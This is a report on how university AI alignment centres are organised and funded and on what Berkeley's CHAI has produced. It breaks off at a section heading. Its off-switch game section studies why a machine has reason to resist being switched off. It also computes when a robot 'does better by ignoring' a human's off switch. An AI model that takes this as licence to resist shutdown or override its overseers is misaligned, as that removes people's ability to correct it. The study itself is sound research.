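# University research centres for AI alignment: how they are organised and funded, and whether they produce scientific progress

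## How does a university house alignment research?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, even when the systems are very capable. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI. Universities have housed such work since 2005 in institutes, centres and professors' groups, funded largely from outside the university. These arrangements bear on the harder question of whether establishing a centre leads to better methods.

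The basic difficulty in alignment is that people can seldom write down what they want in a form a machine can follow. One common remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and developers train the system towards the ones they prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* that the method is useful because, on complex language tasks, judging an answer is easier than writing a good one. The method works less well once the people judging can no longer tell good answers from bad. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for ways round that limit. In one proposal, called debate, the system defends its answer against a challenger, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have checked the answer directly judges whether the defence succeeded.

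No single department covers all of alignment research. Computer scientists study training methods, psychologists and economists study what people value and how far their choices reveal it, and philosophers have usually studied whose values should count when people disagree. When Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, planned a centre in 2016, its main funder, Open Philanthropy, listed possible topics ranging from inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a person's goals from their behaviour) to the long-term stability of values. Early work, much of it about machines that did not yet exist, was even harder to place in a department. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and "a clear disciplinary home", and that his institute at Oxford began with none of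 these.

Because the field has no department of its own, young researchers have to meet the standards of another field's department. Researchers still disagree about which topics count as AI safety, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that such boundaries shape what people read, whom they work with and how others judge their papers.

### What the host controls

A research centre is a named university unit, with its own director and budget, that brings together researchers from one or more departments. It can usually hire people for a few years, but it usually cannot appoint permanent faculty.

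The University of California's published rules show how a university houses research. Under *Regents Policy 7402* (1971), set by the university's governing board, professors serve in departments or in equivalent units that both teach and do research, and the university appoints one only where its budget provides for the post. Only the president can approve an exception. Under the university's *V. Research Units* rules, a research unit that spans several campuses can neither offer formal courses nor make faculty appointments. Its first term is five years, and a successful unit typically lasts fifteen. *Regents Policy 2307* (1993) has the president decide which organised research units open and close, after taking advice from the chancellors and the Academic Senate, and requires that a unit's head normally be a tenured member of the faculty. Under the university's *APM 241*, the chancellor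 or someone the chancellor designates, not the unit, appoints the director.

A university cannot set up such a unit, or keep it going, solely because it has or has been promised outside money. UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Unit (ORU) Procedures* also require proposers to state what funds and space the host will commit. A donor therefore cannot create a unit just by paying for it, because someone inside the university must want it too. A looser centre, such as a named group inside a laboratory, may not have to follow some of these procedures, but the rule on professors still applies to its members.

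Grants also pass through the host university. The principal investigator, usually a professor, holds the grant and is responsible for the work done with it, but the money goes to the university. Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant to UC Berkeley, for example, to support a centre that Russell would lead. At Oxford, a grant had to reach an account within the Faculty of Philosophy before the institute could spend any of it. Sandberg's colleagues once counted 308 emails for this last step alone, for a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a philanthropic funder offered to pay for a larger version of the institute's COVID-19 forecasting project. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers, and the expansion did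 not happen.

Both accounts rely mainly on people from the institute. Sandberg warns that his is biased and incomplete, and Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement. A faculty also has reasons for its paperwork, since it is responsible for contracts and bills. Still, the two accounts agree on how the arrangement worked, and it affected more than grants. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so early candidates had to look plausible to philosophers, and new staff had to fit Oxford's pay structure. From 2020 the Faculty froze both hiring and fundraising. A large part of the institute's biggest grant stayed unspent, which suggests that a centre's income is not a reliable measure of what it can do.

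Most posts in such centres depend on soft money, which is time-limited funding from outside the university's permanent budget. When the grant runs out, the department does not take over the salary, and the post ends. Sandberg argues that short contracts had an advantage at Oxford, where dismissing anyone was nearly impossible. Contracts of two or three years let the institute take a chance on unusual people, and it offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of them. The drawback is that a line of research may take longer than the researcher's contract allows. Open Philanthropy had this in mind when it made a five-year grant at Berkeley, reasoning that long-term support would help Russell recruit.

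### Four kinds of home

The oldest arrangement is an institute inside a humanities faculty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but also drew on computer science, mathematics and economics, and its researchers did not have to teach. AI safety became a major focus only after 2010. At its peak the institute had around 40 staff, and by Ough's account it had grown larger than the Faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Staff were unusually free to choose their topics, but their contracts depended on a faculty that valued a different kind of work. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024, after the Faculty had declined to renew the last contracts.

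Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is closer in subject to its host. It began in August 2016, according to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, places it inside the Berkeley AI Research Lab and says it is supported by gifts from independent donors. Its professors hold their posts outside the centre. CHAI's *Our People* lists computer scientists at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, along with the psychologist Tom Griffiths, who was at Berkeley when the centre opened and stayed on the list after moving to Princeton. Its research fellows are mostly postdoctoral researchers, in temporary posts below faculty level. Russell's assistant works at the centre but is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside non-profit. If the donors left, a centre organised this way would lose its fellows and some of its staff, but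 the professors would keep their jobs and could continue the research. CHAI is still active, and planned to invite about 250 people to its June 2026 workshop in California, according to *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). Stanford's Center for AI Safety has a similar structure, with three co-directors whom Stanford's *Our People* lists as professors of computer science or of aeronautics.

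A centre can also form around a single theme. Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI), at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, studies how to think about AI safety before the relevant systems exist. By the centre's account, early work either dealt with the machines of the day, for instance by keeping self-driving cars from crashing, or reasoned abstractly about agents, power-seeking and intelligence explosions. Now that broadly capable systems exist, researchers can run experiments on concepts such as alignment, which has a concrete form in, for example, the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. The centre welcomes these experiments and wants them to inform theory. It also sees a risk that people who study only today's systems will overlook future problems, which it aims to identify early. Researchers have little evidence against which to check work on what is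 "not yet visible", so the centre aims to keep its theory connected to current results. The centre was operating in October 2026 and is funded by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

Many academics do alignment research without a centre. In December 2025 Pascal Poupart, a computer scientist at Waterloo in Canada, and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton University received a two-year grant from Coefficient Giving to make AI systems safer (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). Such a team needs no director, founding review or building. The professors already have posts, and the grant lets them do more. The team is also easy to overlook because it isn't a separate institution.

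Some professors give their group a name, which makes it look more like a centre than it is. When Vincent Conitzer came to Carnegie Mellon University, he took a main appointment in the computer science department and set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. One of its start-up grants, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, ran from 2021 to 2025. Conitzer was still directing the lab in 2026, according to the university. The lab continued after the grant ended partly because his job never depended on it, though the lab's other gifts may also have helped.

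### Outline, 2005 to 2026

The number of centres grew quickly around 2016. The two that closed, both at Oxford, did so much later. The second to close was the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in philosophy, economics and psychology.

| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | Sandberg |
| 2011–2012 | The institute holds its first conference on AI and hires two technical AI safety researchers | Sandberg |
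| 2012 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk starts at Cambridge | Sandberg |
| 2016 | CHAI opens at Berkeley; the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence starts in the same year | *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*; Sandberg |
| 2017 | The Oxford institute launches a programme on AI governance | Sandberg |
| 2018 | The Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford | Global Priorities Institute |
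| 2020 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes the older institute's hiring and fundraising | Sandberg |
| 2021 | The governance programme leaves Oxford and becomes an independent organisation | Sandberg |
| 2024 | Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute | Sandberg |
| 2025 | The Global Priorities Institute closes at the end of July | Global Priorities Institute |
| 2026 | CHAI holds its tenth annual workshop | CHAI |

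Research on the subject continued after the institutes closed. The staff of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote in their closing statement that AI labs, government agencies, non-profits and specialised academic centres had taken up topics once pursued with difficulty on the margins of one philosophy department.

### Visibility and progress

The opening or closing of a research centre does not show whether anyone has learned how to align an AI system. Institutional visibility is therefore different from methodological progress. Institutional visibility means the outward signs of an established field, such as named centres, grants, conferences, press coverage and citations. Methodological progress means new or better methods, proofs, measurements or tests that help answer the field's questions and that others can use and check.

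Visibility may well help progress. Open Philanthropy argued that the Berkeley centre would make the topic easier to learn about and to choose as a career, and would secure its place within machine learning. This is field-building, spending meant to create a research community as well as particular results. But the two are easy to confuse when judging whether the money worked. When it made the Berkeley grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50 per cent chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of the funder's technical advisers. An adviser's opinion is some evidence about the research, but the forecast could have come true without the centre producing any new methods. Publication counts have the same weakness. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the Oxford institute produced 40 journal papers,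 43 articles and book chapters and five books, and Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served to fulfil grants.

Four signs are better evidence of progress in method.

The plainest sign of progress is that others adopt the method. Ough credits Owain Evans, an alignment researcher at the Oxford institute, and two research scholars there with helping to create a test of whether AI systems give truthful answers, which major developers still use. Such use is stronger evidence than a citation, because people cite many things they never use. But it doesn't prove quality, since a convenient test can spread without measuring what it is supposed to.

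A result also becomes more credible when people outside the original group reproduce the experiment or verify the proof. In alignment, this often depends on whether they can access the model and the code.

Research can make progress by turning a vague question into a testable one. One such question is whether a person can supervise a machine that knows more than she does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe an experimental design for testing this, called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which the model's ability lies between the supervisor's and an expert's. The supervisor tries to get the desired behaviour out of the model, for example by watching a debate, and the expert then assesses how far she succeeded. Researchers hope that techniques that pass this test will also work where no expert exists, but the experiment cannot confirm that, so it may answer a narrower question than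 the original one.

A correct prediction is the most demanding sign of scientific progress. Theorists have long argued that capable AI systems with goals of their own would tend to accumulate resources, because resources help with almost any goal. To turn this argument into a prediction, someone has to say in advance which systems will do this, under what conditions, and what behaviour would count against the claim. A correct prediction is stronger evidence of progress when the result seemed less likely beforehand.

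## Who pays for academic alignment research, and on what terms?

Testing a prediction or reproducing an experiment takes people's time and, in alignment, often a lot of computing. Universities pay the professors, but outside funders cover most of the other costs. Both the form and the amount of funding therefore affect what a group can attempt.

### What each kind of money allows

A centre grant supports a group of people rather than one piece of work. The director can hire researchers before deciding exactly what they will do, and can pay for workshops and administrators. Russell's centre at Berkeley started with a grant of this kind.

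A long centre grant may not be fully secure. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, is paying for two new laboratories, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by Oxford, and the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London (UCL). Computer Weekly reports that the funding runs for six years. But each lab starts with only about £8 million, and further money depends on an assessment in autumn 2026, according to UKSG's *UKRI launches two AI research labs with £60 million investment*. Both labs study fundamental AI, and alignment is at most part of their work.

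A project grant pays for work that the applicant has described in advance, usually over one to three years. It suits a professor who already has a post and a clear question, but works less well for open-ended research because the team has to promise results before it knows what it will find.

Fellowships pay for students. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, runs one that covers a doctoral student's tuition and living costs for up to five years. A student with this kind of fellowship can choose a topic for which her supervisor has no grant. Funders can also give money for students directly to a lab. UKRI has set aside £2 million in each of its new labs for at least ten doctoral students, or at most £200,000 each.

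Gifts carry the fewest conditions. A donor may name a purpose, but the group does not have to produce a fixed list of results and can change direction when an idea fails. Russell's centre relies on gifts for this freedom, but donors can stop giving at any time.

An endowed chair can outlast its donor because the university invests a lump sum and spends only the yearly income on a professor's salary or research. If it pays out 4 per cent a year, for example, £5 million yields £200,000. The department still chooses the professor, who may later change subject. Existing chairs in older disciplines already support some alignment research in this way. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT hold named chairs in economics, and both now work on an alignment project, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).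 Their chairs left them free to take up the subject, but their successors need not continue it.

Companies and governments also donate computing power. This lets academics run experiments on larger models than they could otherwise afford, but it does not cover the salaries of the people who run them.

### The first funders

Private donors paid for most of the early work. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on AI safety. That July the institute announced about $7 million in grants for 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre led by Nick Bostrom. The others averaged roughly $150,000 for up to three years, enough for a student or part of a postdoctoral post. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to fund more of the well-reviewed proposals.

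By 2022 Open Philanthropy was running larger funding rounds of its own. That April it recommended $16.6 million for alignment projects on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. Many recipients were professors who led their own research groups, such as David Bau at Northeastern, Roger Grosse at Toronto and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Several worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

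Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, has a similar programme called AI Safety Science. It announced the programme in February 2025 and in the following months awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects, an average of at least $370,000 each.

Governments began funding this research later. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and it made its first awards, worth about $11 million, that autumn. Applicants had to show how they would establish, with high confidence, that a system with learned parts was safe. The programme covers AI safety broadly, including robots and vehicles as well as language models, so only some of its projects count as alignment research. Two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, shared the cost.

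Britain's AISI began with small grant schemes for safety and security in general. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund with awards of £50,000 to £200,000 and an earlier programme that supports 20 projects on how society can withstand AI-related risks. AISI's main alignment programme is larger.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and partners that joined later raised the total to £27 million. It funds research on preventing harm from misaligned AI at universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world. AISI lists 16 backers, counting itself. They include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia; the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; and philanthropic and investment funds such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

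Applicants first sent in a short expression of interest. Reviewers judged it on the five criteria in AISI's *How to apply*: whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. AISI then gave each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", who spent three or four weeks helping to improve the full proposal. A separate panel made the final assessment, and sponsors had no say in it, so that they would not end up advocating for projects they had helped to shape.

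AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and made 60 awards, so about one applicant in 13 succeeded, compared with six in ten of those shortlisted. The first stage was by far the harder to pass, and the published timetable allowed only about a week for it. Reviewers reading short statements at that speed have little to go on besides the idea and the applicant's record. AISI welcomed people new to the field, but told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback.

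Many of the funded projects apply tools from older disciplines to alignment. Bergemann and Morris use the economics of incentives and information. One of their questions is whether designers can shape an AI system's behaviour in a new way by deliberately making it forget something, which is hard to do with a person. At Stanford, Ganguli and the physicist Eva Silverstein are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. With the usual optimisers, researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions the network will settle on. Silverstein and a colleague designed an alternative whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Ganguli and Silverstein will test whether it works at a meaningful scale and can steer training away from misaligned solutions.

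Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two other Stanford projects. Ben Van Roy plans a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous misaligned system, and a team led by John Duchi asks what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

Not every award went to a university. One supports work by LawZero, a non-profit founded by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, on a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, and the board's stated role is to guide the programme's direction. Even so, it is difficult to keep advisers and applicants separate in a small field.

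AISI's grants come with stricter terms than a gift. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, so the host institution has to spend its own money first. A large university can do this more easily than a small non-profit. The grant can cover a student's work on the project, but not a full four-year doctorate, staff training, or equipment that will mainly be used after the project ends. The team often has a monthly call with its sponsor. If the team cannot finish the project, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back.

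The Alignment Project's grant agreement is with the university, and it ends if the lead researcher leaves for another university. Griffiths's move from Berkeley to Princeton would have ended a grant of this kind. The university owns any intellectual property but must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. Publication rules vary with the project and the funder, and they matter because the field needs outsiders to check its work. AISI advised applicants to clarify the rules before releasing results.

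When AISI announced the awards, it planned to take new applications that summer, but it has since changed its plans. Applications are closed, and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. It is too early to judge the first round by its results, because AISI expected most projects to last six months to two years, with one year as the default, and their public descriptions cover plans rather than findings.

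### What an average award buys

The average award was £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60). Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, but the average gives an idea of what a grant can fund after the university takes its overhead.

Suppose that a postdoctoral researcher in Britain costs the university £60,000 a year, including pension and national insurance contributions. Under one option in AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the host can claim overhead equal to 20 per cent of labour costs. That adds £12,000, so each postdoctoral year costs the grant £72,000. If the team sets aside £80,000 for computing and £10,000 for travel, it has £360,000 left, which pays for five postdoctoral years:

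| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Five postdoctoral years at £60,000 | £300,000 |
| Overhead at 20% of labour costs | £60,000 |
| Computing | £80,000 |
| Travel | £10,000 |
| **Total** | **£450,000** |

The grant would pay for two or three researchers for two years, or fewer if the university also charges some of the professor's time to it.

The £80,000 computing budget would buy 40,000 hours on a high-end processor at an assumed price of £2 an hour, enough to run eight processors day and night for about seven months. A team could do many experiments on small and medium-sized open models, but could not train anything close to a leading one. The Alignment Project can also provide cloud computing credits. If these covered all the computing, the £80,000 could instead pay for about one more year of a postdoctoral researcher's time.

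Overhead rules change the result considerably. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another partner in the Alignment Project, offers its own grant holders a different flat rate in its *Eligible expenditure guidance*. AISI also lets hosts calculate their own overhead. The last row below assumes overhead of 50 per cent on all direct costs, which is in the range that large US research universities charge on federal grants.

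| Overhead rule | Postdoctoral years left after £90,000 for computing and travel |
|---|---|
| No overhead | 6.0 |
| 20% of labour costs (AISI) | 5.0 |
| 25% of labour costs and 5% of other costs (ARIA) | 4.7 |
| 50% of all direct costs (assumed) | 3.5 |

Low overhead benefits researchers but can leave the host university short, because it still has to heat the building and run the payroll. British public funders often openly leave part of the cost to the university. According to UKRI's *Costs guidance for academics*, Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that supports business innovation, usually pays 80 per cent of a project's full economic cost, which includes a share of buildings and central services. If the full cost were £450,000, the university would have to find £90,000. The Alignment Project pays all eligible costs, but where its flat 20 per cent for overhead is less than the real overhead,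 the university covers the difference. A faculty that already doubts the value of the research then also has a financial reason to turn it away.

### Spending money from outside the university

A university's fixed job grades and purchasing rules can prevent a research group from spending its money on what it needs, such as a software engineer for four months or a server by next week. The Oxford forecasting project ran into this problem when it wanted to hire outside engineers.

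The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the outside charity that employs Russell's assistant, offers a way round it. A funder gives money to BERI, which hires a person or buys equipment for the university group, so the university does not have to create a post or handle the purchase.

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 for BERI's staff and its work with Russell's centre, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI had already helped the centre with its website and events, and it could now take on engineers, software developers or illustrators. The funder had the impression that universities often struggle to spend flexibly on such support.

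Later grants supported the research more directly. One of $250,000 was for hiring machine learning engineers to work with the centre, after conversations with professors and students convinced Open Philanthropy that more engineering support would help. The largest, $1,126,160, was for a computing cluster, further computing and a part-time administrator for the machines, according to Open Philanthropy. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group received support through BERI from a much smaller grant of $30,000 over three years.

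The arrangement has drawbacks. An engineer at BERI has no university post, and the group comes to depend on a second organisation that must raise its own money. At Berkeley, that organisation had the same main funder as the centre, so it made spending easier but did not make the income more secure. There is also little evidence of how much it helped the research, beyond the funder's impressions and what the people who wanted the help told the funder. Still, Open Philanthropy chose several times to pay an outside charity when it could have given all the money to the university.

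### Company money and the Nvidia pledge

Companies that build AI also pay for academic research on its safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. Its university grantees include Toronto and Illinois, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Much of the funded work tests whether AI helps with cyberattacks and other harms, so it is safety research but mostly not alignment research.

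OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that frontier labs are best placed to do work that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. If today's main methods fail on more capable systems, research that doesn't depend on them would become especially valuable. This is a good argument for funding universities, though it also suits a company to keep the work on its own models in-house.

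A company may favour research that makes its products look safe, or academics may avoid criticising a funder they hope to approach again. OpenAI says its money did not influence how the Alignment Project chose proposals and only allowed more of the vetted ones to go ahead. A pooled fund under a government institute offers more protection against company influence than direct funding from a company to a professor, but AISI's rules still allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria and publication terms to differ between funders. These rules could give a company influence, though they don't show that OpenAI or any other company has interfered. Publishing each funder's criteria and terms would make it easier to check.

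In the largest recent corporate offer, the chip maker Nvidia pledged on 14 October 2026 to provide computing worth $250 million for AI safety research in Britain. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reports that researchers will use it partly to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The pledge is worth $50 million a year for five years, and the beneficiaries include BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial College London, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026).

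At OpenAI's exchange rate, the first round of the Alignment Project was worth about $36 million, less than the stated value of one year of Nvidia's computing. But the two are hard to compare. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) points out that the pledge is for computing capacity, not grant payments. A group still needs other money to pay the people who design the experiments. The dollar figure also depends on how Nvidia prices the computing, which may cost the company less to provide.

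Nvidia's British cloud partners are to supply the computing, but EconoTimes reported that their names and terms were not yet settled. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that a week after the announcement, Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit. The subjects named so far include the security of open models and the safety of robots and agents, so only part of the pledge is likely to support alignment research.

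Nvidia was already a collaborator of BOLD, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab Festival launches*. It has a commercial interest in academics learning to work on its hardware. That interest is less troubling than a frontier lab's would be, since Nvidia mainly sells chips and has less at stake in whether a particular chatbot passes a safety test. But Nvidia gains when the AI industry thrives, and it may be less keen on research that finds reasons to slow the industry down.

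### Reliance on a few funders

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has helped fund much of the academic research on alignment. It backed Russell's centre and the charity that hired staff for the centre, and it now funds the centre at Carnegie Mellon and the team at Waterloo. It also contributed to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants and the National Science Foundation's programme, so programmes run by other organisations also relied partly on the same donors.

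Funding this concentrated can disappear suddenly. In November 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of AI safety and other causes, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Its staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. Researchers whose salaries depend on grants are especially exposed to such a collapse.

Concentrated funding can also narrow the research. If one organisation's advisers find a line of work unpromising, the people who pursue it may have no other funder. Defenders of the big philanthropic funders can fairly reply that for years few others wanted to fund the field, and Sandberg's account of cautious academic funders supports them. Without these donors the field might have had less variety, since many of its projects would not have started.

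The Alignment Project has improved the situation somewhat. Coefficient Giving is not among its listed partners, and some researchers can now turn to more than one source. Ganguli, for example, received money from Open Philanthropy's 2022 round and later from the Alignment Project. But the project's 16 partners share one application process, so applicants cannot try each partner separately, and a short first review rejected almost nine in ten proposals. Researchers who had been preparing for a second round in the summer of 2026 also found that public money is not necessarily steadier than philanthropy.

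## What has Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI produced?

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) makes a good test case because its funder and its founder both put their aims in writing, and it has now had ten years to achieve them. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, wanted to build a research field, while its founder, Stuart Russell, and his staff wanted to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems".

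### The plan and the money

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre. It expected the centre to make AI safety easier to enter, give the subject standing within machine learning, and let people already working on it spend more time on it and do better research. It was also betting on Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar rank who was more focused on the risks it was worried about.

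The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. He had some other money, including about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but most of it was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy forecast a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be well regarded and spending at least $2 million a year. That forecast therefore depended partly on whether other donors would contribute.

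Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the renewal to 2021. Open Philanthropy puts it at $11,955,246 over five years, a figure it updated in April 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than double the earlier rate. The funder was evidently satisfied, but the renewal doesn't prove that the forecast had come true by 2018.

By June 2022, Open Philanthropy had given the centre more than $17.1 million, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $120,000, so Open Philanthropy supplied about 95 per cent of the three donors' total. Its share of the whole budget was lower, because the professors also had grants from government and elsewhere.

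In April 2022 Russell counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated academics, around 30 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and five staff. In September 2026 CHAI listed ten faculty members, seven research fellows, six other researchers and three staff, as well as students. The list is only a rough guide, because some entries are years out of date, including one that describes a psychologist's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. The 2021 grant was due to run for five years, and it is unclear what the centre spends now or what will replace that money.

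### Assistance games

In most AI research, the designer gives the machine a fixed objective. If the objective is slightly wrong, a capable machine will pursue the wrong thing very effectively. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up earns the most by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

Russell's alternative is a machine whose only purpose is to help people get what they want, which starts out unsure what that is and treats their behaviour as evidence. One obvious way to build it is to have the machine watch people and infer their goals. But someone making coffee efficiently is not teaching anyone how to make coffee, and a good teacher would slow down and explain. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore described the problem as a game between two players who both want the human to do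 well. Researchers now call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set S of possible states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the machine;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible values of θ, which stands for what the human wants;
- a reward function r(s, a_H, a_M; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the machine's action and θ;
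- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a random state and a random value of θ, and only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ r(s, a_H, a_M; θ), over all steps t. Nobody has to program the machine to learn or the human to teach, because both receive more reward if they do.

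In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she makes two paperclips, a robot with no other information will conclude that she prefers them, probably by a good margin, and make 90 more. The total is worth 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own turn but sends a more useful signal. If the robot takes this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, and the total is 1 + 50 = 51.

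The paper also proves that the two-player game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, in which the machine needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. That makes the game much easier to solve than most two-player problems of this kind, though still hard.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors released this work in June 2016, two months before the grant. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied assistants that must work out a person's hidden goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment, not as a player who might teach the assistant. The centre was therefore founded around an existing idea, and its output has to be judged by what it did with that idea.

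### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, November 2016) showed how uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason. The paper acknowledges support from the centre and Open Philanthropy.

The robot moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Only the human knows what the action is worth to her. Both players receive that amount if the action happens and nothing if it doesn't.

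Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
- switching itself off: 0;
- waiting for a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The paper proves more generally that if the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

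The advantage shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 40 per cent, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Above that rate, the robot does better by ignoring her.

In this simple version, the robot should wait only if the human's chance of error is smaller than the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. As the robot becomes more confident, the human has to be more reliable:

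| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate at which the advantage vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off. Sometimes a robot should ignore a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give her an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot extremely unsure of everything, because it would then be of little use, and it would lose more of its usefulness the more actions it had to choose from.

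### Objections to the result

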